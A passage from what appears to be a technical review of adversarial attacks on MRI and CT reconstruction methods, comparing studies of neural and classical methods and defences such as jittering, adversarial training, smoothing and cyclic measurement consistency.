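Genzel and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, giving the networks perturbations designed for TV minimisation, and these did little harm. They exploited weaknesses of TV minimisation that the networks didn't share, such as its preference for flat patches. The attack on the networks had apparently found no weakness as easy to exploit, so it used the allowed perturbation to add ellipses to the data.

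The result is good evidence about networks trained with noise on ellipses, but it does not settle where false structures come from in other networks. When Antun and colleagues ran classical methods on their perturbed data, the artefacts did not appear, so those perturbations must have exploited something specific to the networks. Genzel and colleagues report the transfer test only for ellipses. They compare the false vessels in the knee images with the ellipses only by appearance.

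### The sampling pattern

The fastMRI competition samples only some vertical lines of k-space, whereas these experiments used radial lines. Genzel and colleagues repeated the attack with the competition's pattern. Both TV minimisation and the network were less robust than with radial lines, even though the vertical pattern collected more data (about 23% of k-space instead of 17%). Images from both methods showed line-shaped artefacts.

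The cause is what each sampling pattern leaves out. If the scanner skips a vertical line of k-space, it records nothing about stripes with one particular horizontal spacing, however they vary from top to bottom. Many image changes with vertical structure therefore lie in or near the kernel. Radial lines spread the gaps over all directions. The two experiments are not perfectly matched, because the competition data simulate a single-coil scanner and have a different noise level. But a learned and a classical method show the same weakness, which suggests that the measurements are the main cause.

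This limits how far the favourable knee results apply in hospitals. Omitting whole lines is standard in accelerated MRI, and most later attacks used it.

### Classical methods in multi-coil MRI

Darestani and colleagues attacked four methods separately on the same ten knee images, using 15 coils and a quarter of the usual data. The methods were a U-Net, the unrolled network E2E-VarNet, a classical method that minimises the ℓ₁ norm of the wavelet coefficients, and ConvDecoder, a network that needs no training set because it is fitted to each scan from scratch. The Euclidean norm of each perturbation was at most 8% of that of the measurements.

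To attack the classical method, they searched for an image x and a perturbation z together, by minimising

½‖Ax − (Ax* + z)‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁ − β‖x − x*‖²

where x* is the true image, H is the wavelet transform, and z stays within the budget. The first two terms make x a plausible reconstruction of the perturbed data, and the last pushes it away from the truth. They then discarded x, kept z and ran the ordinary classical method on the perturbed data.

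All four methods were sensitive to perturbations designed for them. Perturbations designed for the U-Net had only a mild effect on the classical method, and vice versa. Antun and colleagues' finding of severe artefacts in the networks' images and none in the classical images therefore does not show that the classical methods were stable.

Darestani and colleagues also tested whether the methods kept small features. In 22 knee images with real abnormalities, E2E-VarNet reproduced the abnormal areas most accurately, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and the classical method. So the loss of detail in some earlier networks doesn't show that learned methods lose detail in general. On knee scans from another source, all four methods lost a similar amount of accuracy. However, the researchers first had to adjust the resolution of the new scans for E2E-VarNet, which was particularly sensitive to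 changes in resolution, much as some earlier networks were sensitive to extra data.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*, tested methods that MRI scanners used long before neural networks. CG-SENSE iteratively solves a least-squares problem to find the image that best fits the data from all coils, and GRAPPA fills in missing k-space readings from their neighbours. The researchers computed a single-step attack on CG-SENSE for 15-coil knee scans at fourfold acceleration. The attack changed the zero-filled image by at most 1/255 of its brightest value, too little to see. CG-SENSE failed visibly, as did GRAPPA and a wavelet-based method given the same perturbation.

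They judged the failures from images and reported no error figures. They also measured the perturbation in the zero-filled image, which makes the amplification look larger than it would if they had compared the error with the change in the measurements. Suppose the forward operator shrinks a certain pattern to a tenth of its size. To change the zero-filled image by 0.01 in this pattern, the measurements must change by 0.1, and the least-squares reconstruction then changes by 1. This error is 100 times the change in the zero-filled image but only 10 times the change in the measurements. An invisible change to the zero-filled image can therefore require a fairly large error in the scanner's measurements.

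In one experiment, researchers designed an attack on a whole unrolled network and then passed the perturbed input through one part of the network at a time. The learned clean-up step hardly changed the image, whereas the data-consistency step visibly damaged it. In this network, the attack mostly exploited the ill-conditioned physics of the coils rather than the learned component.

### Attacks on diagnostic regions and on diffusion models

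In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) attacked a simple U-Net and the more sophisticated E2E-VarNet, either by adding small noise in multi-coil k-space or by rotating the image. They aimed the attacks at regions that matter for diagnosis instead of maximising the error over the whole image. Both kinds of attack could remove relevant diagnostic information. The two networks were similarly sensitive, which surprised the researchers.

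A rotation is realistic because patients do not all lie at the same angle. Unlike noise, it also rotates the correct reconstruction. Rotating an image rotates its Fourier transform, so a scanner that collects fixed lines of k-space captures different information about a tear or lesion at each angle. Some of the loss may therefore come from the sampling rather than the network, and attacking a classical method with the same rotations would help to separate the two causes.

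Researchers hoped diffusion models would make reconstruction more robust because their training does not depend on a particular sampling pattern. In *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model and two supervised networks on brain scans from 1,970 people and tested all three on 108 scans. They designed perturbations for the supervised networks and applied them to the diffusion model. A 1% perturbation designed for a U-Net variant distorted grey matter in the diffusion model's output. Larger perturbations produced grainy artefacts that resembled ordinary noise.

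These attacks did not use the diffusion model's own gradients, so an attack designed for that model might do more damage. A perturbation that works on several methods may do so because the methods share a weakness, or because it put a real feature into the data, as in the ellipse experiment. Han and colleagues suggest that TV minimisation might be more robust, but they did not test it. Reconstructing their perturbed data with TV minimisation would have shown whether the false grey matter was already in the data.

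### A false line in knees and brains

Buğday and colleagues' attack from February 2026, the most recent of these, is the localised attack described earlier, which aims to add a short white line and change nothing else. They attacked networks that others had trained on fastMRI data. In each of 150 steps, they moved the real part of every k-space reading by 0.0000001 in the direction that brought the output closer to the target, and they capped the total change to each reading at 0.000001. They left the imaginary parts alone because changing the real parts was enough.

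The table gives their average results. The input error compares the zero-filled images before and after the attack, and the output figures compare the network's reconstructions before and after.

| Network | Scans | Input NRMSE | Output NRMSE (standard deviation) | Output SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Knee, one coil | 0.01 | 0.17 (0.33) | 0.95 |
| U-Net | Knee, several coils | 0.02 | 0.23 (0.13) | 0.82 |
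| U-Net | Brain, several coils | 0.01 | 0.76 (1.07) | 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet | Knee, several coils | 0.02 | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.93 |
| E2E-VarNet | Brain, several coils | 0.01 | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.98 |

The U-Net's average NRMSE of 0.76 on brains is not typical of every scan. The standard deviation is larger than the average, and NRMSE can't be negative, so some scans had very large errors while many had much smaller ones. Which network is more robust also depends on the scans and the measure. E2E-VarNet did far better than the U-Net on brains, but on multi-coil knees its NRMSE was worse while its SSIM was better.

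Most of the error behind the NRMSE of 0.76 must lie outside the false line. In an image of 320 by 320 pixels, a line of 50 pixels that are each wrong by three times the image's root-mean-square brightness would give an NRMSE of only about 0.07. Buğday and colleagues saw distortions far from the line, including false folds in the brain and changes to the shape of the knee joint, which they considered biologically plausible. A doctor might find these distortions more convincing than a white line, but they also mean that the attack often failed to leave the rest of the image unchanged.

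The final value of the objective, about 10⁻⁸ or less, is weaker evidence of success than Buğday and colleagues take it to be, because the pixel values are also tiny. In the single-coil scans, a change of at most 0.000001 per reading amounted to about 1% of the data, so typical readings were no larger than about 0.0001. The square of 0.0001 is 10⁻⁸, so an objective of this size could be as large as the average squared brightness of the image.

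The experiment used TV minimisation only as a possible detector, comparing its reconstruction with the network's for clean and perturbed data, and did not attack any classical method. The similarity scores for clean and perturbed data overlapped almost completely, so they could not be used to identify which scans had been attacked. This doesn't show whether TV minimisation resisted the attack. Its images may already differ so much from a network's that one more difference barely changes the score, or the false structures may have appeared in both. The experiment therefore shows that these networks are vulnerable, but not that they are more vulnerable than the methods they replace.

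Buğday and colleagues also conclude that such hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone, but their experiment does not test this because it includes no random perturbations of the same size. Finding one harmful direction among many thousands does not show that noise will often point that way. In knee experiments by Genzel and colleagues, random noise of 2.5% raised a U-Net's error only from 8.2% to 8.3%, while the worst perturbation of that size raised it to 9.8%. The networks in the newer study might react more strongly, since Genzel and colleagues used a different network and sampling pattern.

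### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the networks were trained with noise. Genzel and colleagues suspected that those in the earlier study were not, and they found that some of their own networks became unstable when trained without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP failed even though its developers added noise to its training data. The amount of noise may also matter.

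Training on real scans does not solve the problem by itself, because developers usually make training pairs by deleting readings from a complete scan. The input and the target then contain the same noise and agree perfectly at every remaining reading. Genzel and colleagues compare this with an "inverse crime", the practice of testing a method on simulated data that fit its assumptions too well. A network trained this way does not learn to allow for errors in the readings unless its developers add more noise.

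The perturbation budgets are hard to compare because the studies controlled size in different ways. Antun and colleagues only penalised the size of the perturbation, Genzel and colleagues limited its total length, and Buğday and colleagues limited the change to each reading. Zhang and colleagues avoided a limit on each reading because k-space readings are much stronger at the centre than at the edges. Equal changes everywhere can overwhelm the faint outer readings, which carry fine detail, while adding up to only 1% or 2% of the data. A limit on total length also allows this, so the same percentage can correspond to a slight change to the strong readings or a complete replacement of the weak ones.

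The sampling pattern matters too. Genzel and colleagues got their best results for networks when sampling along radial lines, whereas Darestani and colleagues omitted whole lines. The studies also differ in the number of coils. Genzel and colleagues simulated a single coil, even for the knees. Buğday and colleagues judged multi-coil images more vulnerable, perhaps because an attacker can spread the perturbation across the coils.

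The sharpest contradiction among these studies comes from their choice of comparison method. Researchers who attacked only networks found them fragile. Only Genzel and colleagues and Darestani and colleagues designed separate attacks for networks and for a sparsity-based method and measured the errors of both, and neither group found the networks more sensitive overall. Their two studies are the best evidence on whether learning makes reconstruction less robust, while the others mainly show what can go wrong in particular networks.

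Finally, the studies measure different kinds of error. Genzel and colleagues maximised the error over the whole image, which is a poor measure of changes to small details. An attack that added only the 50-pixel line from the example above would produce an error of 0.07, which is smaller than the error their knee networks made without any attack.

### What remains in conflict

Studies disagree about whether data-consistency steps make networks more robust. Genzel and colleagues found that unrolled networks with these steps were usually the most robust. Zhang and colleagues found that the data-consistency step was the weak point, and Morshuis and colleagues saw no advantage for E2E-VarNet over a U-Net. The number of coils may account for some of this. With one coil and a suitably scaled Fourier transform, the forward operator either keeps a frequency at full strength or drops it, so fitting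 the data cannot amplify an error. With several coils, the operator can weaken a pattern without removing it, and restoring the pattern also magnifies errors in the data. Not every data-consistency step does this to the same extent. The network that Zhang and colleagues attacked solves a least-squares problem in each round, whereas E2E-VarNet only moves the image a little towards the measurements. None of these studies compared the two kinds of step under the same attack.

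The transfer results also conflict. Perturbations designed for networks had no visible effect on classical methods in the experiments of Antun and colleagues and a mild effect in those of Darestani and colleagues, but they produced clear false ellipses in those of Genzel and colleagues. Noise in training could explain the difference if it removes easily exploited weaknesses from the network, because the attacker must then put real features into the data. Testing this would require running the same attack on two versions of one network, trained with and without noise, and then reconstructing both sets of perturbed data with a classical method.

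It is also unclear whether networks are more sensitive than classical methods to worst-case perturbations. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review by Heckel and colleagues, found no conclusive evidence that they are. The 2026 attack does not settle the question because it did not include a comparison with classical methods. A larger search could find worse perturbations for either kind of method.

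## Why defences built for classifiers need changing

A defence for a classifier is designed to keep the label the same for every input within a small distance of a photograph. A reconstruction network needs a different kind of defence, because its output has to change when the measurements change. If the output did not respond to small changes in the data, the network would be stable but would miss faint lesions. Researchers have therefore adapted the main defences and developed another that relies on the known physics of the scanner.

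### Jittering and the inverse crime

The simplest defence is jittering, or adding random noise to the measurements during training. Genzel and colleagues drew new noise on every pass through the training data. They also varied the noise level at random between zero and a maximum, because they planned to test each network at many levels.

To test the effect of jittering, they trained an unrolled network for handwritten digits with and without it, and attacked both versions. Without jittering, the error rose sharply once the perturbation reached about 15% of the measurements. They also compared two U-Nets for CT under a 1% perturbation. The U-Net trained without noise turned barely visible distortions in the filtered back projection into obvious ones, and the one trained with noise did clearly better.

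They relate this to the inverse crime described earlier, which can make a method exact on noiseless data but highly unstable. Suppose a detail of strength 1 changes some combination of the readings by only 0.001. A network can recover the detail by multiplying this combination by 1,000, and training without noise never penalises this. If a real scan has noise of 0.01 in the same combination, the error in the image is 10.

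Jittering penalises such large multipliers. For a linear reconstruction, adding independent noise of variance τ² to each reading raises the expected squared error by τ² times the sum of the squared multipliers. With τ = 0.01, the multiplier of 1,000 adds (0.01 × 1,000)² = 100 to the squared error. Leaving out the detail adds only 1, so the network achieves a lower error by leaving it out.

Genzel and colleagues note that jittering is well known not to protect classifiers from adversarial examples. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, random noise moved the score only a hundredth as far as an attack of the same size, so noise added during training would almost never produce a wrong label. A classifier's training loss also depends on the score, but it hardly changes once the score is well on the correct side. The squared error of a reconstructed image doesn't level off in this way, so any amplified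 noise adds to it.

The experiments on ellipses showed that chosen perturbations still do more harm than random ones after jittering. But the damage to an image is roughly proportional to the amplification, so lowering the amplification reduces the harm from both kinds.

### When jittering is the best defence

Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) proved in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* that jittering can give the best possible protection against worst-case perturbations in linear denoising, where the measurements cover the whole image and the only task is to remove noise. In their model, the images vary in only some of the possible directions. The best linear method discards everything outside these directions and multiplies the rest by a factor α between 0 and 1.

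Suppose that the image has length 1, that the random noise in these directions has length s, and that an attacker adds a perturbation of length ε. When there are many directions, the largest error the attacker can cause is close to

√((1 − α)² + s²α²) + αε

The square root is the error without an attack, and it combines the lost part of the image with the remaining noise. The attacker then adds a perturbation in the same direction as this error, and the method shrinks the perturbation by α.

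For example, let the noise level s and the attack size ε both be 0.5. Ordinary training with this noise gives α = 1/(1 + s²) = 0.8, and the worst error is about 0.85. Setting α to 0.6 minimises the worst error, at 0.80. A developer can reach this α without computing an attack, by raising the training noise from 0.5 to about 0.82. But the error without an attack then rises from 0.45 to 0.50.

Jittering is not optimal for every scanner, as a comparison with the main alternative, adversarial training, shows.

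### Training on attacked measurements

In adversarial training, developers attack the network during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. For a classifier f, they adjust its weights to minimise the average over the training examples of

max L(f(x + δ), c) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the training loss and c the correct label. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, adapted this to reconstruction by minimising the average of

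max (‖f(Ax) − x‖² + λ‖f(Ax + δ) − x‖²) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first term rewards accuracy on clean measurements, the second rewards accuracy under attack, and λ sets the balance.

They add a perturbation δ to the measurements because attacks on the image can miss a serious weakness. Suppose a scanner records one pixel at full strength and another at a hundredth of its strength. If an attacker changes the second pixel by 0.01, an exact inverse reproduces that change, so the reconstruction is off by 0.01. If the attacker instead changes the second reading by 0.01, the inverse multiplies that change by 100 and the error is 1. Perturbing the measurements can also represent mistakes in A, the assumed scanner operator. If the real operator is A + B, the measurements of an image x change by Bx, which may not match the effect of any change to the image.

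Searching for the worst δ for every training example takes many gradient steps, and the developer has to repeat the search whenever the weights change. Raj and colleagues therefore trained a second network to produce perturbations that raise the reconstruction error, while training the reconstruction network to lower it. In the first rounds they used only clean measurements, because perturbations designed for an untrained network are essentially random and made the training diverge. For the final tests they returned to projected gradient ascent, so the results did not depend on how good the second network was.

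They report a significant improvement in robustness over other training methods, including for a published low-dose CT network. One of those other methods keeps the network's Lipschitz constant close to 1, which suits classifiers better than reconstruction. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 100 doesn't change any label, so a low Lipschitz constant need not affect its accuracy. The scale of a reconstruction does matter, and a map with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can show at most a hundredth of a change in the weakly recorded pixel above.

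For a linear reconstruction, Raj and colleagues derived the exact solution to their problem. It lowers the largest multipliers to a common value and leaves the others as they are in an exact inverse. The table shows the results of their formula for three pixels that a scanner records at different strengths, with λ = 1, ε = 0.1 and independent pixel values of variance 1. The last column shows the effect of jittering when we choose the noise to give the same largest multiplier.

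| Recorded strength | Multiplier in the exact inverse | After adversarial training | After jittering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

An attacker would put the whole perturbation into the third reading, where the multiplier is largest. The effect is 1 for the exact inverse and about 0.67 for both defences. But jittering also reduces the second pixel to 89% of its true value, which gives no extra protection against this attack. This happens because training with random noise in every reading lowers every multiplier. In denoising, all the recorded strengths are equal, so lowering every multiplier is the right response.

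The formula holds when one perturbation has to serve for all images. Raj and colleagues regard that condition as too weak for training real networks, and the theorem does not extend easily to nonlinear ones. The formula does show where the loss of accuracy comes from, since the third pixel comes out at two thirds of its true value even on clean measurements. When A is well-conditioned, no multiplier is large to begin with, and the loss nearly disappears.

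### Why adversarial training can blur an image

Adversarial training for a classifier assumes that the correct label stays the same after the perturbation. For reconstruction, it assumes that x remains the correct image, which can be false. If δ equals Ar, where r is a lesion, the network is trained to return the healthy image from exactly the measurements that a patient with the lesion would produce. If other training examples include the same lesion in the target, the squared error is lowest for a compromise that shows the lesion more faintly. A larger perturbation budget makes the network more robust but also trains it to suppress stronger features.

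Saberi and colleagues tested adversarial training on MoDL, the unrolled network described earlier. The training removed the artefacts that an attack had caused in knee and brain scans but left the images blurry. Artefacts reappeared when they doubled the size of the perturbation used in training. The training took about 20 hours, and a developer who expects a different kind of attack has to repeat it.

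### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing guarantees that sufficiently small perturbations cannot change a classifier's result. It makes many copies of a photograph, adds different Gaussian noise to each and returns the most common label. If there are two categories, the noise in each pixel has standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This limit is about 0.25 when σ = 0.25 and p = 0.84.

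Reconstructions can't vote in this way, because no two noisy copies are likely to give exactly the same image, but we can average them. If every pixel of the output lies between 0 and 1, averaging over noise of size σ in each reading ensures that a perturbation of length ‖e‖ changes each pixel by at most about

0.4‖e‖/σ

This certificate limits how much the image can change. Someone still has to decide how much change is acceptable, and the guarantee holds even if the original reconstruction was wrong. With σ = 0.01 and ‖e‖ = 0.001, no pixel changes by more than 0.04. But the scanner noise in the earlier example had a length of 1.28, and the limit for a perturbation of that length is about 51, which is useless for pixels between 0 and 1. Lowering that limit to 0.4 would require σ = 1.28, which is 128 times the scanner noise in each reading.

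Averaging can also produce the half-strength tumour described earlier, whereas a vote would return one of the two possible answers.

SMUG, short for smooth unrolling, applies the averaging inside an unrolled network and leaves the measurements alone. According to the description by Saberi and colleagues, each round works as follows. The method makes several copies of the current image xᵢ, adds different random noise η to each and passes them through the learned clean-up network D. It then averages the results and uses the average in the data-consistency step, which finds the image x that minimises

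‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x − average of D(xᵢ + η)‖²

The averaging makes the learned part of the round less sensitive, while the original measurements y keep their full detail, but it does not change how the data-consistency step responds to errors in y. Zhang and colleagues found that this step was the weak point of a multi-coil network, which may help explain why SMUG left noticeable artefacts when Saberi and colleagues tested it under attack. A certificate for the whole network would have to account for both parts of every round, because errors can grow from one round to the next.

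Other defences clean the input before it reaches the network, for example with JPEG compression or TV denoising. A classifier may still recognise a cat after the image loses some texture, but in a medical scan, the fine detail that these methods remove may be what the doctor is looking for.

### Using the scanner's physics as a check

While a label such as "cat" fits too many photographs to recover the original, a reconstructed image contains enough information to calculate what the scanner would have recorded, even at frequencies it skipped. Saberi and colleagues use this calculation in a defence based on cyclic measurement consistency, which works with an existing network without retraining.

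Suppose that an MRI scanner measured lines 1, 5, 9 and so on of k-space, together with a block of lines at the centre. The defence then takes these steps:

1. The network reconstructs an image from the measurements, which may contain a perturbation.
2. The forward operator simulates a new scan of this image that keeps the central block but otherwise uses different lines, such as 2, 6, 10 and so on. The method adds a little noise so that the simulated data resemble a real scan.
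3. The same network reconstructs a second image from the simulated data.
4. The method calculates what the second image would have produced on the original lines and compares this with the original measurements.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each of the other shifted patterns, then changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers the average mismatch. If the change takes the input too far from the version it received, the method brings it back to within a distance ε.

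The method then repeats the procedure on the corrected input until the mismatch stops falling. There are three shifted patterns at fourfold undersampling.

With A for the original scan, A_Δ for a simulated one and n for the added noise, it searches for the corrected measurements y′ that minimise the average over the patterns of

‖y′ − A Rec(A_Δ Rec(y′) + n)‖

where each reconstruction uses the matching sampling pattern. In practice, Saberi and colleagues apply the distance limit to the zero-filled image made from the measurements.

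The mismatch exposes an attack because most of any large error in the first image must be on the lines that the scanner skipped. The data-consistency steps keep that image close to the perturbed measurements, which differ only slightly from the clean ones, and Saberi and colleagues prove that the error on the measured lines is at most a constant times the size of the perturbation. The simulated scan samples some of the skipped lines and passes their error to the second reconstruction, which then fails to reproduce the original data.

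They tested the defence on multi-coil scans with fourfold undersampling. The table gives the average results under attack.

| Defence | Knee PSNR | Knee SSIM | Brain PSNR | Brain SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMUG | 28.2 | 0.79 | 29.7 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training | 34.0 | 0.92 | 34.0 | 0.91 |
| Cyclic correction | 35.1 | 0.92 | 36.4 | 0.95 |
| Cyclic correction and adversarial training | 36.6 | 0.94 | 35.6 | 0.94 |

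The correction also reduced artefacts in four other unrolled networks, including E2E-VarNet. It doesn't require the perturbation's size in advance, since it can start with a large ε and gradually reduce it.

A defence may look strong only because the attacker did not take it into account. Saberi and colleagues therefore designed adaptive attacks, which search for a perturbation that damages the image and also leaves a large mismatch after the correction. The attacker finds one by backpropagating through a fixed number of correction steps. The table below gives average PSNRs on 75 knee images. In the third column, the correction stops after the number of steps the attacker planned for, and in the last it runs until it converges.

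| Correction steps in the attack | No defence | Same number of steps | Run to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | 16.2 | – | 34.7 |
| 10 | 19.2 | 29.5 | 34.3 |
| 25 | 19.3 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| 50 | 20.0 | 33.4 | 34.1 |
| 100 | 21.0 | 33.8 | 34.0 |

An attack planned against 10 steps of the defence works well if the defence stops there, but it loses most of its advantage if the defence runs to convergence. Planning for 100 steps lowers reconstruction quality under the full defence by only about 0.7 decibels more than an ordinary attack does. Saberi and colleagues argue that the attacker faces a conflict, because keeping the mismatch low requires the skipped lines to be consistent with the measured ones, which they take to mean that the reconstruction is good.

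That last step does not always follow. Suppose that the perturbation equals Ar, the data of a lesion, and that the network shows the lesion. The simulated scan then contains the lesion too, the second reconstruction shows it again, and both agree with the perturbed measurements. The method corrects nothing, because a patient with the lesion would produce the same result. It also would not detect a network that draws the same false blood vessel into every image. Checking consistency can therefore reveal that a network has broken down, but not that a plausible image is false. The attacks in these tests maximised the error over the whole image, so the tests do not show how the defence would handle a small, realistic change.

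The correction is also slow and needs a lot of memory. It took 6.8 minutes, which might be at least as long as an accelerated brain examination, and used 21 gigabytes. A network with adversarial training took about 0.04 minutes and used about 0.7 gigabytes.

### Instability that training cannot remove

In the 2020 version of their paper, Gottschling and colleagues argued that several popular remedies do not remove instability by themselves. As shown earlier, any map that recovers two different images x and x′ from nearly the same measurements must be steep. To reduce that steepness, a remedy has to make the map less accurate on at least one of the two images.

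Neither agreement with the data nor more training images will separate x from x′. Training on several sampling patterns can help a network cope with different scans, but each patient's scan still uses one pattern, and its data separate the two no better than before.

Adversarial training addresses the problem, but it cannot fully succeed for two different images x and x′ whose measurements Ax and Ax′ are at most 2ε apart. It trains the network to return x for all measurements within ε of Ax, and x′ for all measurements within ε of Ax′. The point halfway between Ax and Ax′ is in both sets, so whatever the network returns there is wrong for at least one of the images. In the earlier tumour example, this happens once ε reaches about 0.0028. Classifiers of everyday photographs do not normally face this conflict, because images of different things differ by much more than the perturbations.

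Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, analyse the same trade-off for ill-conditioned problems that are not underdetermined.

Despite the trade-off, Gottschling and colleagues prove that an algorithm can avoid hallucinations on the sets of images they construct if it knows which images are possible and may choose a different network for each scan. In the proof, the algorithm uses this knowledge to work out the correct image and returns a network that outputs it. Nobody has such a complete description of real patients, but the result shows that what is missing is information about the images.

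Adding noise during training, known as jittering, is subject to the same limit, yet it clearly helped the networks of Genzel and colleagues. Both findings can hold because networks can be sensitive to small changes in the measurements for different reasons. Some sensitivity serves no purpose and remains only because noiseless training never penalised it. Jittering can remove this with little loss of accuracy. Other sensitivity is needed to tell apart two images with similar measurements, and jittering can reduce it only by making the network less accurate on those images. Gottschling and colleagues accordingly describe training with noise as a simple way to balance accuracy against stability, though not the only one.

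The accuracy lost by training with more noise depends on the scanner. In the two-image tumour example, raising the training noise from 0.001 to 0.01 makes the best reconstruction much less steep, but both patients then get the half-strength tumour. This loses no accuracy if the scanner's noise is also 0.01, because nobody could have told reliably from the data whether the tumour was there. But if the scanner's noise is only 0.001, the same training hides a tumour that could have been detected from the data in nearly every scan.

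## When a diagnosis is read off the reconstruction

A reconstructed image can change by any amount, but many decisions based on it are yes or no. A radiologist reports a lesion or doesn't, and a program labels a nodule benign or malignant. The diagnosis therefore has a decision boundary, like a classifier, even if the reconstruction changes smoothly with the measurements.

### Readable digits with the wrong label

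Genzel and colleagues tested image reconstruction followed by classification on handwritten digits. A simulated scanner took 300 random measurements of each 28-by-28-pixel image. A reconstruction method turned the measurements back into an image, and a basic convolutional network then gave each of the ten digits a probability. They tried several reconstruction methods, including TV minimisation. They regard the set-up as a simplified model of automated diagnosis, such as finding a tumour in an undersampled MRI scan.

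The attacker in this experiment perturbs the measurements but no longer aims to damage the image. If p_k(y) is the probability that the whole chain gives to digit k for the measurements y, and c is the correct digit, the attack is

maximise [largest p_k(Ax + e) among the wrong digits k] − p_c(Ax + e) subject to ‖e‖₂ ≤ η

The label is wrong once this difference is positive. To find e, the attacker backpropagates through the classifier and then through the reconstruction.

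Over 50 test digits, accuracy was almost perfect for small perturbations and dropped to zero as the budget grew, with every reconstruction method. In the example that Genzel and colleagues show, all the reconstructions of a 9 still look like a 9, including those that the classifier labelled as something else. They conclude that such chains remain vulnerable "even if provably robust reconstruction schemes are employed".

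The digits are a toy problem and the classifier had no defences, so we can infer little about hospital scans from the perturbation sizes, but the explanation applies more generally.

### What a stable reconstruction passes on

As shown earlier, a classifier's label can't change while the change to the image is shorter than g/L₂, where g is the correct label's lead and L₂ limits how fast that lead can fall. A reconstruction map with Lipschitz constant L₁ turns a perturbation e into an image change of at most L₁‖e‖, so the label from the whole chain stays the same as long as

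‖e‖ < g/(L₁L₂)

A stable reconstruction has a small L₁, but L₂ can still be large or the lead small. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, a change of length 0.5 brought the image to the boundary. An image of 100 by 100 pixels with a brightness of about 0.5 has a length of about 50, so this change is about 1% of the image's length. If a scanner measures every frequency and an inverse Fourier transform reconstructs the image, L₁ is 1, so a 1% perturbation of the measurements causes a 1% error in the image. That error would look excellent on a noise-to-error curve, but it is enough to move the image to the boundary between cat and dog.

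Lowering L₁ further may not help. A map that halved the brightness of every image would halve the effect of the perturbation, but it would also halve this classifier's score, so the same perturbation would still reach the boundary.

An accurate reconstruction also helps the attacker. As in the tumour example, adding Ad to the measurements of x makes the reconstruction show x + d, where d can now be any change that fools the classifier. In single-coil MRI with a suitably scaled Fourier transform, Ad is never longer than d, so the attacker needs no larger a perturbation than in a direct attack on the image. The reconstruction can block this attack only by failing to show d. TV minimisation suppresses some noise-like patterns, which may force the attacker to use a larger perturbation, but it also suppresses real texture.

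The product L₁L₂ can exaggerate the danger. For example, a reconstruction might multiply errors in one pixel by 10 and leave errors in another unchanged, while the classifier's score depends only on the second pixel, with a slope of 3. The product is then 30, but the slope of the reconstruction and classifier together is 3.

### Changing the predicted malignancy of a nodule

A more robust classifier forces the attacker to change the picture visibly. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2023) attacked six reconstruction methods in this way, using simulated low-dose chest scans and a classifier that predicts whether a lung nodule is malignant. The classifier was adversarially trained because, they note, an ordinary one would change its prediction without a visible change in the image.

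The attack reconstructs the perturbed sinogram, cuts out the region around the nodule and passes it to the classifier. It then adjusts the perturbation to move the classifier away from its original answer. A smooth mask restricts the perturbation mainly to the X-ray beams that cross the nodule, and no reading may change by more than 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the sinogram's intensity range.

The attack changed the predicted malignancy in all 100 test scans, for every method and at every limit. The table gives average PSNRs in decibels before and after the attack at the 1% limit. The last column compares the original sinogram with the one the reconstructed image would produce.

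| Method | Nodule region | Rest of the image | Agreement with original sinogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 31.5 → 22.3 | 30.9 → 30.8 | 33.8 → 33.8 |
| TV minimisation | 31.8 → 22.7 | 32.4 → 32.3 | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| U-Net after filtered back projection | 35.7 → 19.4 | 37.0 → 36.6 | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| iRadonMap (fully learned) | 34.1 → 18.9 | 35.3 → 35.1 | 36.1 → 36.0 |
| Learned gradient descent (unrolled) | 34.9 → 22.0 | 35.8 → 35.7 | 36.5 → 36.5 |
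| Learned primal-dual (unrolled) | 36.0 → 18.3 | 37.2 → 35.1 | 36.5 → 36.3 |

For the U-Net, the typical error in the nodule region rose from about 1.6% to 11% of the brightness range, while the rest of the image and the agreement with the original sinogram hardly changed. The agreement held partly because a nodule affects only a small share of the readings, so an average over the whole sinogram is insensitive to changes in it. The perturbation, typically about 0.2% of the range, was also small compared with the existing mismatch of about 1.5% between the U-Net's clean reconstruction and the noisy sinogram. A data consistency check would therefore be unlikely to distinguish the two versions of the nodule.

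Auras and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier study in which small perturbations produced images that clearly contradicted the measurements. They suggest that the forward operator may explain the difference, since it was the same for every CT scan but varied, and was sometimes unknown, in the earlier study.

Gandikota and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks and, unlike Genzel and colleagues, found networks more sensitive than classical methods. At the 1% limit, PSNR fell from 31.6 to 25.2 decibels for TV minimisation and from 35.7 to 9.5 for the learned primal-dual network. Yet every localised attack on TV minimisation still changed the classifier's answer, so robustness over the whole image was a poor guide to the robustness of the diagnosis.

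In the digit experiment, the image still shows a 9, so someone looking at it would see that the label is wrong. The nodule experiment changes the image itself, so a second reader could make the same mistake. The study did not ask radiologists whether the altered nodules looked real.

### Automated reports and quality ratings

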